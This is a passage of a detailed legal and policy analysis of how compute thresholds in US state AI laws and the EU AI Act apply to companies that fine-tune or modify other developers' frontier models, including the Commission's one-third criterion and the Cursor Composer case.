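For a small company, the consequences would be mild. It would have to publish a transparency report before or when it made the model available to others, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main civil penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, so a small fine-tuner that ignored these duties would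 break the law but not risk those penalties.

The wider reading would be much harder on large companies outside the AI industry. A bank that fine-tuned a frontier model for customer service would probably far exceed the revenue threshold and so have all the duties of a large frontier developer, including sending the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of the model. The expert group that advised California's governor warned that tests based on company size could cover established firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. On the own-compute reading, the compute condition excludes nearly all such firms.

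The own-compute reading could also lead to the odd result that two companies have different duties for the same work. Once a company qualifies as a frontier developer because of one model, it must publish a report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither law limits this duty to models on which the company itself used 10^26 operations. If a laboratory that already qualifies and a start-up that does not each used 10^24 operations to make the same substantial modification to another company's frontier model, only the laboratory would have to publish a report when deploying it.

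### What lawyers have said

Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that the bill did not address companies that adapt and fine-tune other companies' models, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they asked lawmakers to clarify that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The Legislature did not change the definitions. The groups mainly wanted to protect the original developers, and their proposal would not have determined whether whoever modified a model became responsible instead.

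Law firms have since advised clients on both statutes without comparing the two readings. Cooley recommends that companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models assess whether New York's law covers them. The advice is sensible on either reading, but Cooley would have little reason to give it if it were confident that only a company's own operations counted, because hardly any company uses 10^26 operations to modify a model.

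Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) leans toward the opposite reading. It advises an organisation to determine whether "its current training" of frontier models exceeds the threshold or is intended to exceed it. It states that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, but it doesn't mention companies that fine-tune those models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* restates the rule for a model's total computing power but leaves open whose operations count toward a company's status as a frontier developer.

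Some summaries omit a disputed condition in the legal definition of a frontier developer, which concerns the computing power that the person has used. An article in the National Law Review, for example, describes a frontier developer under California's law as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Someone who fine-tuned a frontier model and relied on that description would conclude that the law covered them, because fine-tuning is a form of training.

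No court, attorney general or agency in either state had ruled on the question by early December 2026, and New York's act had not yet taken effect. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues say that one of the choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53 is which companies the law should cover.

### The fixed threshold in the vetoed bill

California lawmakers had earlier written a much clearer rule for fine-tuning. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer. A model fine-tuned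 with fewer operations would have been a "derivative" of the original. Under the final version, the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model.

At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference at first. Once prices had fallen by more than half, some fine-tuning could have passed the compute threshold while costing too little to bring a new developer under the law.

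The bill also gave the original developer some responsibility for small changes made by others. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable precautions to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. If a company added 10^24 operations to a laboratory's model trained with 2 × 10^26, the modified model would have been a derivative, and the laboratory would have had to anticipate changes of that kind. SB 53 contains no such rule about derivatives.

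For modifications of models already above the threshold, SB 1047 would have covered more companies than the own-compute reading of the current laws does, but fewer than the inherited-compute reading. A company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to modify a 2 × 10^26 model would have become the modified model's developer under SB 1047. Under the current laws, that company is a frontier developer on the inherited-compute reading but not on the own-compute reading.

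However, the fine-tuning rule would not have solved the problem of the two halves. A company that added 6 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 would have used twice the amount the rule required, but the rule would not have applied because the base model was not a covered model.

New York also removed a spending test that would have excluded companies that only do light fine-tuning. The original RAISE Act covered large developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, as Cooley explains. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000, so a company that had done only that much fine-tuning would have been far below both amounts.

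It is hard to infer much from these deletions. Lawmakers may have dropped the tests because they thought the words "has used" already excluded companies that did only light fine-tuning. They may equally have been focusing on the $500 million revenue test, which now separates the companies with heavy duties from the rest.

### Who can settle the question

The California Department of Technology can only advise on which developers SB 53 should cover. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change this by regulation, but the Legislature removed that power and asked the department for annual recommendations instead. The first set is due by January 1, 2027. The department's consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer until June 1, 2026. It gave the current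 wording and proposed no changes. In August, the state's register of reports to the Legislature, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no recommendations as filed.

The review's criteria, which include early determination, simplicity and outside verification, favour the own-compute reading. A company knows how many operations it plans to use, and its data-centre operator can confirm how many chips it rented. To calculate an inherited total, the company would also need the base model's training compute, which the original developer may never have published. Two careful companies fine-tuning the same base model could then estimate that figure differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covered them.

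The department could recommend that the law state the own-compute rule explicitly and add a threshold for modifiers, as SB 1047 did. That threshold would close the gap in the case of the two halves only if it applied to any modification that takes a model over 10^26 operations, even if the base model was below it.

Lawmakers may be considering much broader changes by the time they receive the department's recommendations. In November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, recommended baseline safety standards for all AI developers, along with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the Legislature adopted standards for every developer, it would matter less which companies count as frontier developers.

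Until the Legislature acts, a California court could decide the matter. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers, so a dispute might begin with a wealthy company that had modified another's model and published nothing. An employee could also raise the issue, because California's whistleblower protections apply only to frontier developers, but of any size. If a small fine-tuner dismissed a safety employee for reporting a danger and the employee sued under those protections, the court might first have to decide whether the company was a frontier developer.

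New York can act more quickly. Its act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed". The office can't replace the statute's definition, but it could issue a rule explaining whose operations count, subject to court review. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the advantages of having legislators provide a clear and legitimate definition while an agency adds technical detail that it can update. California has no equivalent power, so the two states could apply the same words differently.

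The office must also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. If the list included a company known mainly for modifying other companies' models, that would suggest the company's lawyers had adopted the wider reading or did not want to risk relying on the narrower one.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois has adopted most of the same language. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York.

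The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, has the same definition of a frontier model but a shorter definition of a frontier developer. The shorter definition covers a person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits the words "the person has used, or intends to use". This makes the inherited-compute reading somewhat easier to defend, because "using computing power" could describe how the model came about as well as what the person did. But every frontier model meets the specifications, so the phrase would still be redundant if the base model's operations counted.

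The interpretation also matters more in Illinois, where large frontier developers will have to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028. If the law is read to count inherited compute, the bank with the customer-service model could be one of those developers.

More states may copy California's definitions, and any that do will also copy their ambiguity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing industry practice, had become law. California's definitions come from a law of the more modest kind.

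The federal government has not settled the matter either. An executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for frontier models gives no compute threshold and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, Crowell & Moring reports. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Its duties increase with the developer's size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If Congress defined "frontier developer" in law, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with that definition, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allowed.

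## The European Union: when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

When a company modifies somebody else's model, the European Commission compares the compute the company used with the compute used to train the original. If the company used more than a third as much, the Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model. In California and New York, it is unclear whether the company must count the original model's compute as its own.

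### From the Act to the one-third criterion

According to the AI Act's preamble, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Act does not specify when a modified model counts as a new one or who is then responsible for it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the Commission's guidelines as an attempt to fill both gaps. The Act is more explicit about AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's study, explains that someone whose changes result in a high-risk system may become its new provider under the Act itself.

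The European Commission borrowed an idea from product law for its approach to modified models. Its handbook on EU product rules, the Blue Guide, says that a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

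Few companies could apply that test confidently, so the Commission added an indicative criterion based on compute. A modification meets it if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model, or equivalently, more than a quarter of the combined total.

Both figures depend on which of the Commission's two meanings of training compute applies. Suppose a modifier uses compute equal to a quarter of the base model's training compute to update the parameters, and the same amount again to generate private training data. If the base model is an ordinary general-purpose model, only the compute used to update the parameters counts, and the modifier stays below the threshold. If the base model poses systemic risk, both amounts count, and the modifier is well above the threshold.

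The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a company that used half the base model's compute on a training run that achieved very little could argue that it had made no significant change. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm guide, supports that argument, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers when they cross the one-third line and also materially change the model. A modifier can also change a model's behaviour and risks a great deal with little compute, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out, and on the wording of the Commission's test it could then be a provider. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company below the line can therefore expect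 the Commission not to treat it as a provider, although neither the test nor the answers bind a court.

A company can also become a provider without modifying the model, in which case the one-third criterion does not apply. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission considers the second company the model's provider.

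### Why the line is relative

The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, although a fixed number of operations would have been simpler to apply. By the usual formula, training a dense model's P parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D operations, and training them on M additional tokens takes about 6 × P × M. The ratio is M/D, which doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A company that modifies the model therefore exceeds the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

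For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is therefore 5 trillion additional tokens. Training on that many tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with one billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for one with 400 billion. The small model's threshold is 400 times lower in FLOP, but each token also takes 400 times less compute. The Commission wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, and by this arithmetic the relative threshold does not discourage them.

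The Commission's threshold treats models with the same number of parameters differently if they were trained on different amounts of data. A modifier who trains on 5 trillion additional tokens becomes a provider if the base model was trained on 10 trillion, but not if it was trained on 30 trillion. The same new text may well change the more thoroughly trained model less, but the Commission does not give this as a reason.

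When it published the guidelines in July 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion. It described the criterion as primarily forward-looking and said its approach might change as the technology and market evolve.

### When the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute

Many developers don't publish their training compute. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider must record its computational resources in the documentation it keeps for the authorities. The Commission lists intended tasks, architecture and training data among the information a provider must give to businesses that build on the model, but it does not list compute.

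The guidelines therefore include a fallback for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the base model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose a base model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A modifier who knows this figure can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider. For a modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-fiftieth as much. A modification that used 10^25 FLOP, or 2 percent of the base model's compute, would therefore make the second modifier a provider with all the duties for systemic risk, but not the first.

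The difference can be even larger for ordinary models. A company that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modification used less than 1 percent as much. But if the company could not find out or estimate the original number of tokens, the fallback threshold would apply, and the modification would exceed it.

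Modifiers thus have a strong incentive to estimate the base model's training compute. Even a rough estimate helps. If a modifier estimates 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is wrong by 30 percent, the true threshold is still at least 1.2 × 10^26. The original developer can spare its users this work by publishing the model's training compute, but it has no duty to them to do so.

The Commission does not say how hard a modifier must try before it can claim it "cannot estimate" the figure. For an open-weight model, the number of parameters is public, so the modifier may lack only the number of tokens, and outside researchers often publish estimates. A modifier that relies on such an estimate would want to keep a record of it, because the Commission could later argue that the estimate was too weak and that the fallback applied.

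The fallback also works only if the modifier knows whether the base model poses systemic risk. That usually depends on whether the model's training compute, which the modifier doesn't know, exceeded 10^25. The two fallback thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so a wrong guess could change whether the modifier counts as a provider.

### What the new provider must do

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has fairly light duties, because the Act's preamble limits them to the modification. The company must document what it changed. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used for the modification. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Companies that release the modified model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation and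 representative requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

The Commission justifies these duties on the grounds that a modification of this size probably changes the model enough that regulators and businesses building on it may need to know about the changes. It also expects the modifier to have used a significant amount of new data, which is relevant to copyright. The original developer remains responsible for the original model, so both companies may have duties at once, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes.

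If the base model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. The modifier therefore has the full set of systemic-risk duties for it. The Commission's answers to common questions mention only the limited duties, so a company that read only those answers could badly underestimate its duties.

The duties are heavier because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, at least to some extent. Its risk assessment may be the only one done for modifications below the one-third threshold.

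A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. The usual two-week deadline applies, so a company that firmly decides in March to use another 10^26 FLOP to modify a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model can't wait until training starts in June to notify it.

With its notification, the modifier can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The best argument is usually that the model does not match the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. The Commission will not accept that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

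### The gap just above 10^25

The table applies the criterion to five cases. It assumes that the modifier knows the base model's training compute and that all the compute went into updating parameters, so the narrow and cumulative totals are the same.

| Base model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Modification as a share of the base | Combined total (FLOP) | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
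| 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 | 0.5% | 2.01 × 10^26 | No |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 67% | 5 × 10^24 | Yes, with duties limited to the modification |
| 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 37.5% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |

The two readings of the state laws give different results for the first two cases. In the EU, the company that adds half a percent has no duties as a provider, while the company that does half the training has all of them. Taken together, these results seem more sensible than those under either reading of the state laws.

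The last two cases produce models with the same total training compute, but only one of the models has a provider with duties for systemic risk. A company that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP meets the one-third criterion and becomes the provider. The base model's compute counts too, so the total is above 10^25 FLOP and the Act presumes systemic risk.

A company that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model also brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. However, the company has used only 22 percent of the base model's compute, so it is not the provider under the Commission's criterion. The original developer's model is still below the threshold, and the developer had no part in the modification. The modified model therefore appears to have no provider to carry the duties that the Act places on providers.

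The Commission could respond that taking a model over the systemic-risk threshold is a significant change, whatever the fraction. That would be consistent with its general test, since the one-third criterion is only an indicator of whether that test is met. It could also rely on the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name. A modifier would reply that the Commission has told companies that they become providers only above one third. The Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk would not settle the dispute, because designation changes the model's status without identifying its provider.

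The gap is fairly narrow. A modification takes the total over 10^25 FLOP without meeting the criterion if m is greater than 10^25 − b but no greater than b/3. This is possible only if the base model used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because with a smaller base model, any modification that takes the total over 10^25 also uses more than a third of the base model's compute. A model in the gap can total at most about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, a third above the threshold. Under the own-compute reading of the state laws, by contrast, two companies can produce a model at twice the threshold without either becoming a frontier developer.

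An estimation error within the Commission's 30 percent margin can change the result. If the base model in the fourth case actually used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within that margin, the modification would be only 32 percent of that amount, and the modifier would no longer meet the criterion.

### What the consultation draft proposed

In April 2025, the Commission had proposed a rule to close this gap in a draft it released for public comment, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. A company that modified a model below the systemic-risk threshold would have become a provider with systemic-risk duties if the compute used to train the base model and to modify it exceeded 10^25 in total. The rule would have applied only if the company knew the base model's compute or the Commission could reasonably expect it to know. The Commission explained that otherwise nobody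 would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to do so.

That explanation still holds, but the final guidelines' section on modifiers omits the sum rule. The Commission does not explain why. It may have thought the rule unnecessary, since the guidelines' annex already adds the base model's compute to the modified model's total. But the annex determines only whether the model is above the threshold, while the draft rule also made the modifier responsible for the model.

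The draft also used fixed thresholds, regardless of how much compute the base model had used. A company modifying a model would have become a provider if it used more than a third of the training-compute threshold for that class of model. This was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, because the draft set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure.

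A fixed threshold is harsher on large models because they reach it with less training data. To reach the lower of these thresholds, a company would have had to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 560 billion tokens, but a 400-billion-parameter model on only 1.4 billion. Even routine fine-tuning of the larger model might have made the company a provider.

The draft set the line at a third of the threshold, while the final version sets it at a third of the base model's own compute. The two are easy to confuse, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the versions, says that the same threshold applies in both. But for a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the draft's line was about 3.3 × 10^24 and the final one is 1.7 × 10^26. The final version keeps the draft's approach only as a fallback, so modifiers who can't estimate the base model's compute are treated much as they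 would have been under the draft.

The consultation ran from April 22 to May 22, 2025. The Commission also took advice from experts and showed a later version to the member states on June 30, before publishing the final guidelines on July 18. The final text is more favourable to modifiers than the draft. It drops the sum rule, and its relative line is higher than the draft's fixed line for any base model above the relevant threshold.

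### Modifying a model on someone else's servers

The criterion applies only to a downstream actor, a company that is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A company that downloads a model and trains it on its own computers usually fits this definition clearly. The definition is harder to apply when a company fine-tunes through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model running on the developer's servers, because the customer supplies the training data and chooses some settings, but the developer runs the training on its computers and keeps the resulting weights.

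The Commission says in a footnote that deciding who modified a model requires a case-by-case assessment, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer keeps control of the weights, the Commission might decide that the developer made the modification. The one-third criterion would then not apply. The customer's version would remain part of the developer's model, and the developer would be responsible for it.

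A good practical argument for this is that the developer can monitor the fine-tuned version, withdraw it and protect it from theft, while the customer can do little of that. But the customer may be the only one who knows what the training was for. The Commission says only that control "may be" important, so a customer that chose the data, designed the training and sold the result under its own name could still count as the modifier.

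For most customers this makes no difference, since they use far less than a third of the base model's compute. It could matter for a company that does very large-scale reinforcement learning through a hosted service.

### A real case: Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's Composer models are the clearest public example of modifications large enough to test the criterion. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code. It then updated all the parameters using reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

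Digital Applied quotes Lee Robinson as saying that a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times the base model's compute, or nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor gives its share as 85 percent, which is about 5.7 times the base model's compute and seventeen times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports Robinson's quarter as a share of pre-training. In that case, Cursor's overall share would be even larger, because its reinforcement learning would be additional to pre-training.

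Either of two doubts alone would leave Composer 2 above the line, but both together might not. First, the percentages may be shares of GPU-hours. In that case, Composer 2 would fall below the line only if Cursor's chips performed less than a ninth as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, and the range of utilisation that Denain and Wu assume in their main text allows at most a sevenfold difference. Second, some of Cursor's compute went into writing answers during reinforcement learning, which may not count for an ordinary base model. Even if that were three quarters of Cursor's operations, the rest would still equal about 75 percent of the base model's compute. But if the percentages are shares of GPU-hours and three quarters of Cursor's operations are also excluded, Composer 2 would fall below the line once Cursor's chips performed less than about 44 percent as many operations per hour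 as Moonshot's. For Composer 2.5, the figure would be about 24 percent.

The training arrangement doesn't suggest that Moonshot modified the model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot says that Cursor accesses Kimi K2.5 through a hosted platform for reinforcement learning, under an authorised commercial partnership. The platform belongs to a third company, Fireworks AI, and Cursor ran the project for its own product. Even if Fireworks AI carried out some of the training, Cursor could still be the provider, because the Act's definition includes a company that has others develop a model and markets it under its own name.

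It is harder to decide whether Composer is still a general-purpose model. Cursor calls Composer 2 a specialised model, and a model that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. The consultation draft included an example in which the developer of a model trained only on code might be able to show that the model was not general-purpose. The final guidelines omit that example and state that text includes code.

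Composer 2 also differs from the model in that example because Cursor started from a general model and trained it further on data that was mostly, but not entirely, code. Cursor's report lists answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs among Composer 2's uses, and the model can also search the web. Composer 2 is unlikely to have lost most of the base model's wider abilities, though only tests could show how many remain. If Cursor could show that it had made the model truly narrow, it would have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, even though it would have changed the model's generality significantly.

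If the models are general-purpose, they may also count as posing systemic risk, depending on whether their training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of pre-training to pass that threshold, so the base model was probably below it. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3 (14.8 trillion), the base model took 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2 would then total about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, too close to the threshold for an outsider to be sure which side it falls on, and Composer 2.5 would total about 1.9 × 10^25.

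Cursor could still argue that a coding model does not match the most advanced models overall. Its own figures give that argument some support. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent, against 82.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on another coding benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 did at its default setting, and Cursor advertises Composer 2.5 as offering "frontier-level coding".

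Selling Composer only inside a programming tool would not avoid the duties, because the Commission considers a provider's model to be on the market once a product containing it is on the market. The transition period for older models doesn't apply either, because Cursor released both models in 2026. Cursor says it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This next model will not raise the same question, because there will be no base model to compare it with.

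### Enforcement since August 2026

As far as published reports show, the Commission had not publicly applied the one-third criterion to Cursor or any other modifier by early December 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has started with the original developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Those companies can formally complain about a provider, so a dispute over a modified model could begin with one of its business customers.

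There was also no sign of a revised version of the guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to April 28, 2026 in one place and July 18, 2026 in another, but both dates are probably mistakes, since the Commission's text is dated July 18, 2025 and the firm describes the same thresholds. The changes the firm lists from the Digital Omnibus on AI include nothing on modified general-purpose models.

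To apply the criterion, the Commission needs reliable compute figures from two companies, and it relies largely on what they report. Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A modifier that concludes it is below one third does not have to report the calculation at all.

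## Does computing power show that a modification matters?

The one-third criterion rests on the idea that the computation in a modification shows how much the modification changed the model. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The more computation goes into training a model, the more capable the model becomes.
2. A modifier who adds a large enough share of the base model's training compute therefore changes the model significantly.
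3. A modifier who adds a smaller share does not.
4. So the share of added compute shows whether a modification is significant.

The Commission calls its criterion indicative, so these premises need to hold only in most cases. But the claim about smaller shares doesn't follow from the other two. Even if heavy training changes models a great deal, light training could too. Almost all modifications are light, so whether the criterion is right in most cases depends on the claim about smaller shares.

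### Whether more compute brings more capability

Scaling laws support the first premise as long as developers keep the same training method. When the method changes, a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many of them in both subjects, and a few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model took 10^26 operations to train.

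Capability also depends on how much computation a model uses to answer a question, and no law counts that computation as training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for a roughly hundredfold cut in training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match one trained with 10^26 FLOP by using that much more computation per answer.

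None of this refutes the scaling laws, but it limits what they can show about modifications. The laws predict the effect of more training of the same kind, while people who modify a model usually want a different kind, such as reinforcement learning instead of text prediction, or medical notes instead of web pages. CERRE (2025) warns for similar reasons that compute thresholds may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

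### The proposal for a 15 percent line

The Commission has published no calculation to show why one third is a large enough share of added compute to change a model significantly. Pistillo and Villalobos calculated a figure for a slightly different purpose. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Counting all of it would have covered a great deal of routine work, but counting none would have let a developer train a model to just below the threshold and then continue under the name of fine-tuning. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", Pistillo and Villalobos set the line at the smallest amount of extra compute that detectably improves a model.

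Their calculation uses a scaling law from the 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model:

L ∝ C^(−0.15)

L is the loss on test data, C is the training compute, and the symbol between them means "is proportional to". If a developer multiplies the compute by k, the loss is k^(−0.15) times what it was. From the data in the Chinchilla paper, Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss, the usual measure of random variation, at about 1 percent. To be 95 percent certain that an improvement is real, they therefore look for a fall of about two standard deviations, or 2 percent. The required increase in compute follows from setting the new loss at 0.98 times the old:

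k^(−0.15) = 0.98, so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A modifier thus needs 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15 percent to avoid false positives. Fine-tuning would count toward the threshold only if it exceeded 15 percent, whether in one step or several, and then all of it would count. The same formula gives the effect of other shares, including the Commission's.

| Added compute, as a share of the original | Predicted fall in loss |
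|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 15% | 2.1% |
| 33% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 9.9% |

The formula supports one feature of the EU's approach, which is measuring a modification's compute as a share of the original model's. It predicts the same percentage fall in loss from the same percentage increase in compute, whether the base model took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. If a regulator uses compute at all, that share is therefore a better measure of change than a fixed number of operations.

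It gives much less support to any particular share. The 15 percent depends entirely on what researchers can detect, and a change they can only just detect is not necessarily one that regulators should care about. If the random variation in the loss were half as large, a 1 percent fall would be enough, and the line would drop to about 7 percent, even though the modified models and their risks would be the same.

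The result also depends on how much of the loss training can remove. Text is partly unpredictable, so researchers usually include a floor in their scaling laws, a loss that remains however much compute a developer uses. The calculation above has no floor. If half of a model's loss were irreducible and the exponent of 0.15 applied only to the other half, a 2 percent fall in the total would require a 4 percent fall in the reducible half, which would take 31 percent more compute instead of 14.4 percent. That happens to be close to the Commission's one-third threshold, but a different floor would give a different figure.

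If the Commission had set its criterion at 15 percent, the company in the European case that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would be the provider, because it uses 22 percent of the base model's compute. Modified models above 10^25 FLOP could still lack a provider, but only up to a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP now.

The 15 percent line was intended to decide which modifications count, and used that way it would have made the state laws less strict. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 1.2 × 10^25, an increase of 13 percent. California counts all of the added operations, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Under the 15 percent rule, the total would stay at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold.

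Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their rule would spare small organisations. They estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so using 15 percent of that compute would cost more than $15 million. They also found that fewer than ten developers worldwide had models above 1.5 × 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. The argument works for models of that size, but for small models, neither a 15 percent nor a one-third threshold restricts the duties to large companies. At the same price per operation, 15 percent of the compute for a 10^23 model, the smallest that the EU normally treats as general-purpose, costs only about $15,000, and one third costs about $33,000.

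### Why a pre-training formula may mislead

The loss in the scaling law measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of ordinary text. Pre-training teaches the model to do this, so extra compute lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning rewards something else, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. A model can become much better at writing proofs while predicting web pages no better, or even slightly worse. There is therefore no reason to expect the scaling law to predict how much a given amount of reinforcement learning compute will change a model.

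Average loss can also hide the effect of training on specialised data. If a company trains a model on chemistry papers, the model's loss may fall sharply on chemistry but barely change on general text. An average over all text would make the change look trivial, even though it may have affected the only ability that matters to a regulator worried about chemical weapons.

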